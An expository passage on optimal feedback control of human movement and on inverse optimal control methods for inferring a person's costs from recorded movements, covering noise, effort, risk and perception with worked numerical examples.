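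The formula implies a harsher trade-off between speed and accuracy than people face. To hit a target half as wide, a person would need half the standard deviation and therefore four times as many steps. Fitts's law, a rule derived from experiments, gives the duration of a movement as a + b · log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance, W is the width of the target, and a and b are constants, so each halving of the width adds the same amount of time. The step calculation leaves out how slowly muscles respond and the mechanics of the arm. Harris and Wolpert included both, looked for the shortest movement that would put a fingertip on the target 95% of the time, and obtained durations that followed Fitts's law.

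In comparisons with earlier recordings, the model also reproduced the symmetric speed curve of small eye movements and the long slowing-down phase of large ones. For the arm, it gave a bell-shaped speed curve that hardly changed when the arm's inertia was doubled or halved, which fits the finding that people return to this curve after practicing with a load. When people draw an ellipse, they slow down in the tight bends, and their speed varies roughly as the radius of the curve to the power 1/3. The simulated arm gave a power of 0.32. The model produced these patterns without rewarding smoothness or penalizing effort.

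Noise therefore affects which plan is best, as well as scattering movements around it. The Boltzmann-rational model can miss the effect on planning. In Ramachandran and Amir's version, each action's value assumes that the person will act perfectly from the next step on, so the modeled person never slows down near a full cup to allow for an unsteady hand. An observer using that version would have to explain the slow reach in another way, such as by a preference for slow movements.

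### Correcting only what matters

Harris and Wolpert's model fixes the commands before the movement starts, which is reasonable for a quick reach but not for one that lasts long enough to correct. Todorov and Jordan added corrections in 2002, in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*. In their theory, a person uses sensory feedback during the movement to minimize the expected sum of the task error and an effort cost. This feedback is noisy and delayed (by 50 milliseconds in most of the simulations), so the person keeps a running estimate of the hand's position and velocity. The estimate combines the feedback with the predicted effects of the person's own commands. A rule then converts each estimate into the next command. The person optimizes this rule, and the path results from following it rather than from a plan.

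The theory predicts that people will correct a deviation only if it interferes with the task. Todorov and Jordan call this the minimal intervention principle in a companion paper, *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*. In one of their simulated tasks, two points start 20 centimeters apart and must stop at the same place, wherever that is. If both points drift two centimeters to the right, the gap between them is unchanged, so no correction is needed. If only one drifts, moving each point one centimeter takes the least effort, because the squared commands add up to 2, compared with 4 if one point makes the whole correction. The point that did not drift therefore also moves, much as people's limbs and joints compensate for one another. In the simulations, the two points always stopped close together, but where they stopped varied a great deal.

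If people correct only the errors that matter, their paths should vary little at the targets and more between them. Todorov and Jordan tested this prediction on people moving a hand through a series of targets. In one experiment, participants passed through either 5 or 21 targets along a similar path, and the variation rose and fell more when there were 5. Movements through 5 targets were also faster and so noisier, but a simulated person who tried to follow a fixed path at the same speeds did not show this pattern, because the noise raised the variation by about the same amount everywhere.

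The same effect appeared in older data from eight people, who either moved through six targets or traced smooth curves. The difference between the largest and smallest variance along the path, divided by the average variance, was 2.10 for the targets and 1.43 for the curves. This comparison is less direct because the two tasks did not produce the same average paths.

Variation in a person's movements is evidence about their goal. If a woman's hand takes a different route each morning as she carries a cup, but the cup always stays level, she probably cares about keeping it level and not about the route. An observer who averaged the mornings together to find her "intended path" would discard this evidence and infer a goal she doesn't have.

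### Putting numbers on effort and error

In Todorov and Jordan's model, the penalty for effort is the average squared command multiplied by a weight, r. Doubling a command quadruples its penalty, so it is better to spread effort over time. If r is too large, the best strategy is not to move at all. Todorov and Jordan set r by hand to 0.002 for most tasks, which was large enough to have some effect but small enough that the simulated hand did not stop unrealistically short. For a heavier simulated arm that needed much larger commands, they reduced it to 0.00002. The weight therefore depends on the units and the model of the body, so we can learn little from its value in one model about how much a person dislikes effort in another.

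Squared costs are popular partly because they make the best control rule easy to compute. Todorov warns that they also make the models less realistic, citing Körding and Wolpert (2004) to argue that people are unlikely to penalize errors of every size by their square. In pointing, the penalty rises roughly with the square of the error for small errors and then levels off, so people treat a very large miss as not much worse than a large one.

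This affects where people aim. Suppose that 80% of someone's throws land one centimeter to the left of where they aim and 20% land four centimeters to the right. The average error is zero, so a person who minimizes squared error aims straight at the target. Now suppose that every miss of more than two centimeters counts the same as a miss of two. The person then does better by aiming one centimeter to the right, because 80% of throws hit the target exactly and the rest miss by more than two centimeters either way. An observer who assumed squared errors would see that the throws land one centimeter to the right on average and conclude that the person wanted them to land there.

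People also care how much their losses vary. Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, had six participants steer a virtual ball toward the center of a line. The ball took one second to reach the line, and random forces pushed it sideways. Participants lost points for the square of the final error and the square of the force they applied, and were asked to keep their average loss low. Each completed 1,400 trials, with two levels of random force and two penalty rates for the force they applied.

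Someone who cares only about the average loss should respond the same way to a given ball position at both levels of random force. When losses are quadratic, future random forces add the same expected loss whatever the person does now, so stronger forces are no reason to push harder. This holds for noise of a fixed size but not for signal-dependent noise. Nagengast and colleagues adjusted the controls so that participants' hands moved about as far at both levels. Yet five of the six participants still corrected more strongly under larger random forces when the penalty for control was low, and four did when it was high. These participants accepted a sure loss from controlling the ball to reduce an uncertain loss from missing.

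A simple model of risk aversion adds a multiple of the variance to the average loss. Suppose one strategy always loses 10 points and another loses 0 or 18 with equal probability. The second has a lower average loss, 9, but a variance of 81. If each unit of variance counts as 0.02 points, its total is 10.62, so the safe strategy is better. Nagengast and colleagues estimated each participant's risk aversion separately under two penalties for control, and the two estimates agreed for five of the six participants.

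They also ruled out several other explanations, including sensory noise and delays. A penalty that levels off would not explain the result either, because it makes large misses matter less, which encourages risk-taking. The sample was small, but the experiment shows how ignoring risk would distort an inferred goal. An observer who, like Obermayer and Muckler, took stronger corrections as greater concern about error would think that participants' priorities had changed when the random forces grew, even though the penalty for an error had stayed the same.

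### Stiffening the arm in advance

Corrections arrive too late for some tasks. Someone drilling a hole cannot wait more than 50 milliseconds to find out the drill has slipped, so they tense opposing muscles beforehand. This stiffens the joint, which resists a disturbance immediately. The usual versions of optimal feedback control represent this poorly because they assume the body responds linearly to commands, whereas a muscle's stiffness depends on how active it is.

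*Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems* (Berret and Jean, 2026) combines the two strategies. In its model, each command is a planned part plus a correction proportional to the gap between where the person thinks the limb is and where it should be. The plan accounts for how noisy and late the corrections will be. The person minimizes squared muscle activity plus squared task error. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so Berret and Jean replace it with an approximate one that tracks only the average movement and the spread around it.

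Berret and Jean first simulated a forearm balanced upright for five seconds by two muscles. As they increased the sensory noise or the delay, the best strategy used more stiffness and weaker corrections, even though stiffness takes effort. They then simulated reaching with six muscles while a force pushed the hand away from a straight path, more strongly the further it strayed. The simulated arm was stiffest when it faced this force without vision, and it was less stiff when there was no force. Both results agree with earlier experiments on people, but Berret and Jean collected no new human data.

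A tense arm is therefore weak evidence about what someone wants. If the woman grips her cup more tightly in a dark room, she may care no more about spilling than before. An observer whose model allows only corrections would see no use for the extra muscle activity, and might infer that she doesn't much mind effort. Better light would reduce her effort without changing her goal.

### Is effort a preference or a limitation?

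An effort cost may stand for something people want to avoid, such as fatigue, or for a limitation, since larger commands are noisier. Todorov and Jordan give both as reasons not to correct harmless deviations. In a simple model, the two have exactly the same effect on the average movement. Suppose a person uses n pushes to move a cursor a distance D and wants to minimize the expected squared error plus r times the sum of the squared pushes. The total is

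(D − sum of pushes)² + (k² + r) · (sum of squared pushes)

The best pushes depend only on k² + r, so an observer who sees only the average movement cannot tell noise from effort.

Suppose Ana and Ben each use four pushes to move the cursor 10 centimeters. Ana has fairly steady hands and dislikes effort (k² = 0.04, r = 0.16). Ben has unsteady hands and does not mind effort (k² = 0.20, r = 0). Both should make pushes of 2.38 centimeters and stop, on average, about half a centimeter short, but the standard deviation of their stopping points should be about 1 centimeter for Ana and 2.1 for Ben. An observer who measures this scatter can work out k and attribute the rest of the shortfall to effort.

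The difference affects how much a given machine would help each of them. Suppose they keep making the same pushes, and each squared centimeter of error counts as one unit of penalty. A device that removed the scatter would reduce Ben's penalty by 4.5 units and Ana's by only 0.9. A motor that took over the work but reproduced the scatter would reduce Ana's penalty by 3.6 units and leave Ben's unchanged. A machine that moves the cursor by itself should move it all the way to the target for either of them, because copying their average movement would reproduce the half-centimeter shortfall, which neither of them wants.

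An experimenter could check the diagnosis by removing the scatter in software while leaving the pushes as hard as before. Ben should no longer fall short once he adapts, but Ana should still stop about 0.4 centimeters short. Pointing at a computer suits this kind of test because the designer controls how the computer responds. *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* (2021) models the user's body and the computer as a single system, with signal-dependent noise in the commands and further noise in what the user observes.

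The existing evidence does not settle which reading is right. Harris and Wolpert's model reproduced many features of movement without any penalty for effort, so those features are not evidence that people dislike effort. But the results don't show that people are indifferent to effort either, and everyday experience gives reason to doubt that they are. The safest choice is to model noise and effort separately and measure the noise directly. Even then, any effect of effort that remains may not be a simple dislike. A patient doing exercises to recover the use of an arm wants to make the effort, so a machine that took over the work would defeat the purpose.

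### Could these models fit anything?

A common objection is that almost any movement is optimal under some choice of costs. In Armstrong and Mindermann's extreme case, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does. The history of the field partly supports the objection. Maximizing smoothness and maximizing final accuracy both predict bell-shaped speed curves, and researchers have also proposed minimizing changes in the torque at the joints. Katayama later proposed minimizing changes in muscle stress. Todorov and Jordan chose the effort weight by hand and adjusted the noise levels until the overall variability roughly matched the experiments, so that match is not evidence for their theory. Critics have also proposed that people plan as if there were no noise, and that their movements vary because they combine this plan with noisy estimates of the body's state.

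One argument for optimal control models is that they explain many observations with a few assumptions. Harris and Wolpert used one principle for eye movements, reaching and drawing, rather than a new cost function for each. Todorov (2004) argues that optimal control has brought previously unrelated findings into what may become a unified theory. This is a good reason to prefer these models to a separate rule for each task, but it is weaker evidence about any particular cost function, because several can produce the same curve.

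Nagengast and colleagues have a stronger reply, because they set the penalties for error and control themselves, in advance. The standard model therefore made a prediction that could fail, and it did fail for most participants, which shows that the model could not fit just any behavior. They then had to add a parameter for risk, which made the model more flexible again, but they could check that parameter by estimating it twice. Todorov and Jordan's test with 5 and 21 targets is convincing for a similar reason, because it depended on where the variation rose and fell, and adjusting the overall noise level could not have produced that pattern.

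The reply works best in the laboratory, where experimenters can assign points, although people may not care about those points exactly as instructed. Natural movements, such as reaching for a cup of coffee, have no assigned points, so an observer has to estimate the costs from the recording to learn what the person wants. The objection then applies in full unless the observer limits the possible costs beforehand and tests the estimate on movements that were not used to make it.

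## Recovering a person's costs from recorded movements

The most direct way to estimate a person's costs from a recording is to guess the costs, compute how the person would move if the guess were right, and compare those movements with the recorded ones.

### The two-level method

The observer starts with a list of candidate costs, such as energy use, jerk and final error, and assumes that the person minimizes a weighted sum of them:

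total cost = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

Each C is a candidate cost added up over the movement, and each w is an unknown weight of zero or more. The inner level of the calculation finds the movement with the lowest total cost for the current guess at the weights. The outer level measures how far this movement is from the recorded one and changes the weights to reduce the gap. The two levels alternate until no small change to the weights reduces the gap further.

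Suppose that, in the cursor task, a person with perfectly steady hands uses four pushes to move a cursor 10 centimeters, and minimizes the squared error plus r times the sum of the squared pushes. The recording shows a stop at 9.52 centimeters. A guess of r = 1 predicts a stop at 8 centimeters, which is too short, so the observer lowers r. A guess of 0.1 predicts 9.76, which is too far, and 0.2 predicts 9.52. The observer keeps the weight on error at 1 throughout, because only the ratios between weights can be inferred from a recording.

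With a realistic arm model and several costs, each guess at the weights may take minutes to evaluate. The search can also get stuck at a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves even though a quite different set would fit better.

### Reaching for a bar

The choice of task matters as much as the search. When people reach from one point to another, several costs predict almost the same path, so researchers cannot tell from the recording which one applies. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011) used a task in which the predictions differ. Twenty seated people looked at a tall vertical bar, closed their eyes and touched it in one quick movement. They were free to touch it at any height, so the height they chose was evidence about the costs of moving the arm. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting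 postures, 2,000 movements in total. Most people kept returning to the same part of the bar.

The eight candidate costs came from earlier theories:

- the jerk of the hand
- the jerk of the joint angles
- the acceleration of the joint angles
- the torque (turning force) at the joints
- the rate at which the torque changes
- the mechanical energy spent
- the activity of the motor neurons
- the length of the path, measured in a way that takes account of the arm's inertia

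Berret and colleagues modeled the arm as two rigid segments moving in a vertical plane under gravity. For each person, they looked for one set of weights that would reproduce the average path from all five postures. This took roughly 10,000 forward solutions. They restarted the search from different guesses to guard against local minima, and the weights were fairly stable.

For the most typical participant, energy made up about 58% of the total cost and joint acceleration about 28%. The fitted weights can't be compared directly because the costs have different units. This person's path-length cost, for example, had a sizable weight but contributed less than 1% of the total. Across all participants, energy averaged about 40% and joint smoothness (acceleration and jerk together) about 35%. Fifteen of the twenty showed a clear mixture of energy and joint acceleration. The fit found no energy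 cost for two people who varied a great deal in where they touched the bar, and the fitted movements differed from their real ones by more than 6 centimeters on average, compared with 1.7 to 4.6 for most of the others.

The curvature of the hand's path shows why a mixture did better than a single cost. From two of the postures, most people's hand paths bent slightly upward. Minimizing joint acceleration alone predicted paths that bent strongly downward, and minimizing energy alone predicted too much upward bend. Berret and colleagues then applied one mixture to everyone, weighting energy ten times as heavily as acceleration, and it matched the paths better overall than any single cost. However, joint smoothness alone better predicted the height of the touch, to within about 5 centimeters, compared with about 8 for the mixture.

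This is good evidence that no single cost on the list explains these reaches. It is weaker evidence for the particular mixture, because Berret and colleagues got the 10-to-1 ratio from the same recordings they used for the comparison. For some postures, reaches to a long stretch of the bar also had costs within 10% of the minimum, so we can infer little about how people weighted the costs from the exact height they chose there.

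Another difficulty is that the inner level computes a single movement without noise. Berret and colleagues had to leave out theories based on noise because these did not fit their mathematical framework. If Harris and Wolpert are right that smooth movement is a by-product of avoiding noisy commands, the 35% share for joint smoothness may reflect a limitation of the arm. The mixture also consistently predicted too short a slowing-down phase. People spent 42% of the movement speeding up and the rest slowing down.

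### Putting the noise into the model

*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) starts from optimal feedback control. It replaces the distance between two movements with the probability of the recorded movement if the person has a given set of costs.

The model describes the body and the senses with two equations:

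xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + ξₜ + εₜ C uₜ

yₜ = H xₜ + ωₜ + δₜ D xₜ

The state x lists the quantities that matter at time t, such as the position and velocity of the hand and the force in the muscles. A describes how the state changes by itself (a moving hand keeps moving), and B describes the effect of the motor command u. ξ is ordinary noise, whose size never changes. The last term is signal-dependent noise, because it multiplies the command by ε, a random number with an average of zero. C sets how fast this noise grows with the command. The second equation gives y, what the person senses. H picks out the quantities the person can sense, ω is ordinary sensory noise, and the last term is sensory noise that grows with the quantity sensed. The full model allows several signal-dependent noise terms in each equation.

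The person minimizes an expected quadratic cost:

J = E[ Σₜ (xₜᵀ Q xₜ + uₜᵀ R uₜ) ]

E means the average over all the noise, the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row so that each term becomes a weighted sum of squares and products, and Q and R hold the weights. In the reaching task, this comes down to four terms:

(final position − target)² + (v · final velocity)² + (f · final force)² + r · (squared commands)

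Someone who wants to stop at the cup without knocking it over has a high v. The observer has to find v, f and r.

As in Todorov and Jordan's model, the person bases each command on a running estimate of the state, written x̂:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = A x̂ₜ + B uₜ + Kₜ (yₜ − H x̂ₜ)

uₜ = −Lₜ x̂ₜ

The first line is the person's filter, which predicts the next state and then revises the prediction by K times the gap between what the person sensed and what they expected to sense. The second line is the controller, where L sets how strongly the person responds to the estimated state. Signal-dependent noise makes the person's uncertainty depend on the size of the commands, so one can't compute K and L separately, as one could with only ordinary noise. A standard approximation instead alternates between finding the best L with K fixed and the best K with L fixed, until both stop changing.

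### The observer's belief about the person's belief

Given any guess at the person's costs, the observer can now compute how the person would respond to an estimate x̂ of the state. But the camera records the person's hand, not their estimate. Schultheis and colleagues therefore distinguish two inference problems. The person infers the state from their senses, and the observer infers the person's estimate from the recording.

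The observer represents what they know about x̂ as a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and updates it at every time step:

1. From the current belief about x̂, the observer predicts the next recorded state and the person's next estimate together.
2. The observer works out how probable the actual recording was under that prediction.
3. The observer uses the recording to revise the belief about the person's new estimate.

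Multiplying the probabilities from the second step gives the likelihood of the whole recording:

p(x₁, …, x_T | θ) = p(x₁ | θ) · Πₜ p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, θ)

θ stands for the unknown parameters, T is the number of recorded steps, and Π means that the terms are multiplied together. The observer looks for the θ that makes this product largest. The calculation is approximate because the noise in the hand depends on a command that the observer does not know exactly, so the true prediction is not quite a bell curve. Schultheis and colleagues replace it with a bell curve that has the same average and spread. If the recording also misses part of the state, such as muscle force, the observer tracks a belief about that part in the same way.

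Suppose the woman's hand is 10 centimeters from her cup. The observer expects her estimate of the distance to be 10 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 1. Under the costs being tested, she covers half the distance she thinks is left in each step, with a random error whose standard deviation is a tenth of the step's size. The observer therefore predicts a move of 5 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Uncertainty about her estimate and the unsteadiness of her hand each contribute about half of the variance. She then moves 5.7 centimeters, and the observer attributes half of the extra 0.7 to her hand and half to an overestimate of the distance. Because she covers only half the distance she perceives, an extra 0.35 centimeters of movement implies an overestimate of 0.7, so the observer concludes that she probably thought the cup was 10.7 centimeters away.

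The cup is now 4.3 centimeters away, but until her senses correct her, she probably thinks it is about 5.35, so she should next move 2.7 centimeters. An observer who assumed that she knew the true distance would expect 2.15. After seeing her move 2.7, the observer might conclude that she corrects errors more strongly than they had thought, and therefore cares more about errors.

A single step is weak evidence about her costs. If different costs would make her cover 60% of the distance she thinks is left, her first move of 5.7 centimeters is only about 1.3 times as likely under those costs as under the original ones. But a recorded reach has dozens of steps, and the observer can multiply the likelihood ratios from all of them.

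### Testing the likelihood method

Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated reaching, simulated eye movements and 2,000 randomly generated problems, and applied it to recorded reaching movements of a monkey. The simulations test accuracy, because the true parameters are known. The random problems test whether the method works beyond the two tasks it was designed around. The monkey's recordings show that the method can handle real data, but they cannot confirm that the inferred costs are right, because nobody knows what costs the monkey was minimizing.

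The most informative result comes from comparing three observers with different assumptions about noise. The simulated movements contained signal-dependent noise. One observer assumed this kind, another assumed ordinary noise, and a third assumed ordinary noise with the correct average size. Schultheis and colleagues measured errors in the inferred parameters on a logarithmic scale, so each error corresponds to a factor by which a parameter is too large or too small. They do not give the base of the logarithm, so the table shows the factors for both of the usual bases.

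| Noise that the observer assumes | Error on the log scale | Factor, if natural logarithm | Factor, if base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-dependent (correct) | 0.027 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Ordinary | 1.766 | 5.8 | 58 |
| Ordinary, with the correct average size | 0.702 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

On either reading, only the correct noise model recovers the parameters to within a few percent. Getting the average size of the noise right removes much of the error, but the remaining factor of two is still large, especially for v and f, which are squared in the cost. If v is wrong by a factor of 2, the inferred penalty for moving at the end is wrong by a factor of 4. If v is wrong by a factor of 5.8, the penalty is wrong by a factor of 34.

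An observer might hope to avoid the problem by averaging many movements, so that the noise cancels. Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, proved that this works for ordinary noise but not for signal-dependent noise. With ordinary noise, the average movement depends on the costs alone. With signal-dependent noise, it also depends on the size of the noise. When the state is a single number, and A and B are both 1, the strength of the person's response is

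L = z / (r + z + c²(z + zₑ))

Here z is the future cost of leaving an error uncorrected, zₑ is the cost of errors in the person's own estimate, and c is the size of the signal-dependent noise. As with Ana and Ben, noise weakens the response just as the cost of effort does. If r = 0.1, z = 1, zₑ = 0 and c = 0.5, the person's response is 1/1.35, or about 0.74. An observer who leaves out the noise term needs r = 0.35 to explain the same response, so they infer an effort cost 3.5 times the true value.

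These tests favor the method because the movements came from the same equations that the successful observer used. The error of 0.027 therefore measures the method's accuracy when its human model is exactly right. The tests do not show that people's noise follows those equations. They do show that a wrong assumption about noise leads to errors in the estimated costs, and that these errors can be large.

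### A close fit with the wrong weights

Even the correct noise model can lead to wrong costs if the observer estimates too much at once. Karg and colleagues built a two-level method that adjusts the costs and the noise until the model reproduces the average and variance of the recorded movement. They tested it on a simulated hand, modeled as a one-kilogram point that moves in two directions, with 24 unknown parameters. They gave the method the exact averages and variances, as if they had recorded infinitely many reaches.

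The fitted model reproduced the movement almost perfectly, accounting for at least 99.9% of the pattern in each average and 96.5% in each variance. But its weight on final velocity in one direction was nearly five times the true value, and its weights on effort were off by 41%. The method recovered the motor noise to within 3% but overestimated one source of sensory noise by a factor of almost 700. Karg and colleagues found a similar weakness in their simulations with ordinary noise. They attributed it to the person's filter, which compensates for noisy senses, so sensory noise has little effect on the movement. The search may also have missed the best fit, since it checked only a grid of values. More data would not have fixed either problem.

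It is therefore safer to estimate only a few weights and measure the rest separately, for instance by testing how precisely a person can judge the position of their hand. A close match to the recording justifies checking the inferred costs but doesn't confirm them.

### Costs that change during the movement

Another way to improve the fit is to let the weights change during the movement. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with recordings of two people from the bar experiment. They divided each reach into equal phases and gave each phase its own weights on seven candidate costs. Instead of the two-level method, they used the path version of the Boltzmann-rational model. An arm can take infinitely many paths, so in each round the method compares the recorded reaches with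 just one other movement, the latest it generated from its weights. It then changes the weights to make the recorded reaches more likely, and keeps the change only if the predicted movement gets closer to the recorded reaches.

Mehrdad and colleagues fitted the weights to ten reaches per posture by one person, then tested the weights on that person's other reaches and on the second person's. The table gives the typical error in the joint angles.

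| Weights | Reaches used for fitting | Other reaches, same person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10.4° | 10.9° | 11.5° |
| Six phases | 6.4° | 7.7° | 7.9° |
| Eight phases | 5.6° | 7.0° | 8.2° |

Weights that changed during the movement predicted new reaches better than fixed weights did, so the improvement was not just overfitting. Using eight phases instead of six improved predictions a little further for the same person but not for the second, which suggests that some of the extra weights reflected one person's habits.

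The same group then asked whether one changing set of weights could serve everyone. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) used 15 of the original participants and allowed up to one set of weights for every two recorded samples. With separate weights for each person and posture, the average error was 9.6 degrees, compared with 15.4 for the fixed weights of Berret and colleagues. They report an error of 11.2 degrees for the universal weights, a reduction of 28%. But the overall figures behind this result are identical, to the last digit, to those given for weights fitted to each person, and they do not match the results for the separate postures, which average about 12.5 degrees, a reduction of about 19%.

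The baseline was also at a disadvantage because Berret and colleagues chose their weights to match the path of the fingertip, whereas Mehrdad and colleagues fitted and scored joint angles. The 2025 study made a fairer comparison by using the same method for fixed and changing weights, but it involved only two people.

In both studies, the penalty on joint acceleration was highest near the start and end of the reach. Energy hardly mattered, although it was the largest cost in another group's 2011 analysis of recordings from the same experiment. Mehrdad and colleagues argue that the earlier weights fitted the joint angles too poorly to support any conclusion about energy. They also note that the weights were scaled differently. The arm models differ too, since muscles build up torque gradually in the earlier model, while torque can change instantly in the later ones.

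### Changing goals or a missing limitation?

The changing weights may mean that people care about different things at different moments of a reach lasting about 0.7 seconds, such as speed at first and precision later. But fixed goals combined with a limitation that the model leaves out could produce the same pattern.

Suppose a person uses two pushes to move a cursor toward a target 10 centimeters away. They care only about finishing as close to the target as possible, and they don't mind effort. The random error in each push has a standard deviation of half the push's length, and they can see where the cursor is before the second push. Their best strategy is to aim to cover 80% of the remaining distance each time. On average, the first push is 8 centimeters, the second is 1.6, and the cursor stops 0.4 short. The first push can be much larger than the second because the second can correct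 the first's error.

An observer whose model has no noise would predict two equal pushes under any fixed effort cost, which fits badly. If the cost can change between pushes, weights of 0.05 for the first and 0.25 for the second reproduce the average movement exactly. The observer would then wrongly conclude that the person came to dislike effort five times as much within a single movement, when the person's goal never changed and did not include saving effort.

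The movement model in both reaching studies omits noise and corrections. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that people avoid large accelerations partly because this reduces signal-dependent noise. If so, the acceleration cost reflects a human limitation, and a robot with steadier motors would not need to copy it. The high penalty at the start of the movement could also reflect a limitation. Muscles take time to build up force, and in a model where torque can jump immediately, a high penalty on early acceleration would imitate that delay.

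Neither study fits a model with noise and fixed costs to the same recordings, so the question is open. Measuring the scatter between reaches would help settle it. A model without noise predicts the same movement every time from the same starting point, while a noise model predicts how the scatter grows and shrinks along the way. An experimenter could also add random disturbances to the hand without changing the task. If the acceleration weights shifted as a fixed-cost noise model predicts, that would favor a limitation over a changing goal as the explanation.

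### What the methods cannot yet handle

To account for noise, the 2021 likelihood method simplifies the body by using linear equations. A real arm is nonlinear because the torque needed to turn the shoulder depends on how far the elbow is bent. Later methods approximate such a system as linear around each point of the movement. The 2021 method also requires quadratic costs, which excludes the energy cost used by Berret and colleagues, the absolute value of torque times speed. It therefore cannot be used to test whether their mixture of energy and smoothness would still hold if the model included noise.

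Computing time used to limit how many costs researchers could try. The two-level method solves a full movement problem for every guess, and Mehrdad and colleagues say it usually takes several days. The likelihood method takes less computation because each guess requires only one set of gains and one pass through the recording.

Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems under noisy observations*, avoid repeated solutions altogether. They search at once for a cost ℓ and a function V, the lowest total future cost from each state, that together satisfy

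ℓ(x, a) + α · E[V(next state)] ≥ V(x)

for every state x and action a. α is a discount factor below 1. The inequality means that no action can do better than the best one, and for the actions that the person took, the two sides must be equal. Both conditions are linear in ℓ and V, so the search has no misleading local minima, even for a non-linear system. Wang and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true cost as the data grow and the approximation becomes finer.

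The method corrects for noise in the recording, such as errors in a camera's measurements, and assumes that the observer knows the distribution of that noise. It models the person as seeing the true state and acting optimally. If the woman misjudges the distance to her cup, the model doesn't include her estimate x̂ of the state, so the method would have to explain her error through her costs.

Schultheis and colleagues include that estimate, but they still assume that the person knows how their own body responds and how noisy their senses are. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar mug that is lighter than it looks will lift it too fast, because their filter and controller are optimal for a heavier mug. An observer who computes the filter K and controller L from the true weight would read the jerky lift as a sign that the person does not mind spilling.

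## Allowing for what the person sees and believes

The person who lifts the unfamiliar mug too fast is acting on a false belief about its weight. People also know when their beliefs are vague, and make an effort to improve them. Someone who wakes at night and wants a glass of water may walk to the light switch first, even if the kitchen is in the opposite direction. An observer who assumes that this person can see in the dark could explain the detour only by supposing that the person likes being near the switch.

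### A detour to the light

Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, studied this mistake with a standard test problem called the light-dark domain. A simulated agent moves around a flat room and has to be at a target after 50 steps. It perceives its own position with an error whose standard deviation is σ times its horizontal distance from a light at position 5. With σ = 0.2, the error is 1 unit when the agent is five units from the light and 0.1 when it is half a unit away. The agent tries to minimize the cost

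J = (x_T − p)² + Σₜ [ ½uₜ² + c(xₜ − 5)² ]

The first term is the squared distance from the target p at the end. The second is effort, where u is the movement command. The third penalizes only horizontal distance from the light, so c measures how much the agent likes the light for its own sake.

Straub and colleagues simulated 100 paths of an agent with c = 0 and σ = 0.2. The agent had no liking for the light, but it went there first to find out its own position, and then went to the target. The researchers then tried to recover c, σ and p from the paths with two methods. Their own method extends the 2021 likelihood method, which tracks what the person probably believes, to non-linear systems, and it gave values close to the true ones. The other method was a version of the Boltzmann-rational model for continuous movement, with no model of perception. It gave the right target, but it attributed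 the detour to a desire to be on that side of the room.

Suppose, for example, that going straight to the target leaves the agent unsure of its position by 1 unit, which adds 1 to the expected squared distance at the end. The detour takes 0.3 in extra effort but reduces the uncertainty to 0.2 units, which adds only 0.04, so the detour is better by 0.66. An observer who thinks that the agent always knows its position sees no reason for the extra effort. Random error would not produce the same detour every time, so the observer has to conclude that being near the light is worth at least 0.3 to the agent.

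This example involves a single agent. In the same paper, Straub and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 agents that had different values of σ and c, and the results were less clear-cut. The method without perception failed completely to estimate σ, but its estimates of c were about as good as those of the full method, and its estimates of the target were better. The test did not cover agents with no liking for the light, since c was always between 0.01 and 1. The example shows that the mistake can happen, but we don't know how common it is.

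Other simulations in the paper suggest why c is hard to infer. When an agent already goes to the light to see, adding a liking for the light hardly changes its path. Agents that planned as though they could see perfectly went to the light only if they liked it. An experimenter could tell the two motives apart by lighting the whole room, since someone who only wanted to see would then go straight to the target.

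The full method also did better on four other simulated tasks. For each task, Straub and colleagues drew 100 sets of costs and noise levels and simulated 50 movements with each set. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value, so 0.11 means a typical estimate was off by 11%.

| Task | With a model of perception | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
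| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

These figures combine errors in the costs with errors in the noise levels. In the reaching task, the simpler method did worst on the noise levels, so the errors in its costs alone may have been smaller than the table suggests. The simulated agents also perceived and moved as the full method assumes. In particular, the full method represents a belief as one best guess with bell-shaped uncertainty around it. Someone who thinks her keys are either in her coat or on her desk has a belief with two peaks, which this method would represent badly.

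### Following a target on a screen

Simulations cannot show whether people's perception works as the models assume. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, tested this by estimating perceptual noise, the typical error in where a person sees an object, from people's movements and comparing the results with a separate measurement. They reanalyzed data from three people who had used a mouse to follow a blurry blob as it moved at random across a noisy background. The blob had six versions, some harder to see than others. The same people had also taken a standard perceptual test, in which they saw two blobs one after the other and compared their positions. Because that test requires almost no movement, it gives a separate estimate of perceptual noise.

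Straub and Rothkopf fitted four models to the tracking data. Each adds something to the one before.

| Model | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Perceptual noise only; the cursor simply shows the person's best guess of where the blob is |
| Optimal actor | Also unsteady hand movements and uncertainty about where the cursor is |
| Bounded actor | Also a cost of effort |
| Subjective actor | Also beliefs about how the blob moves, which may be false |

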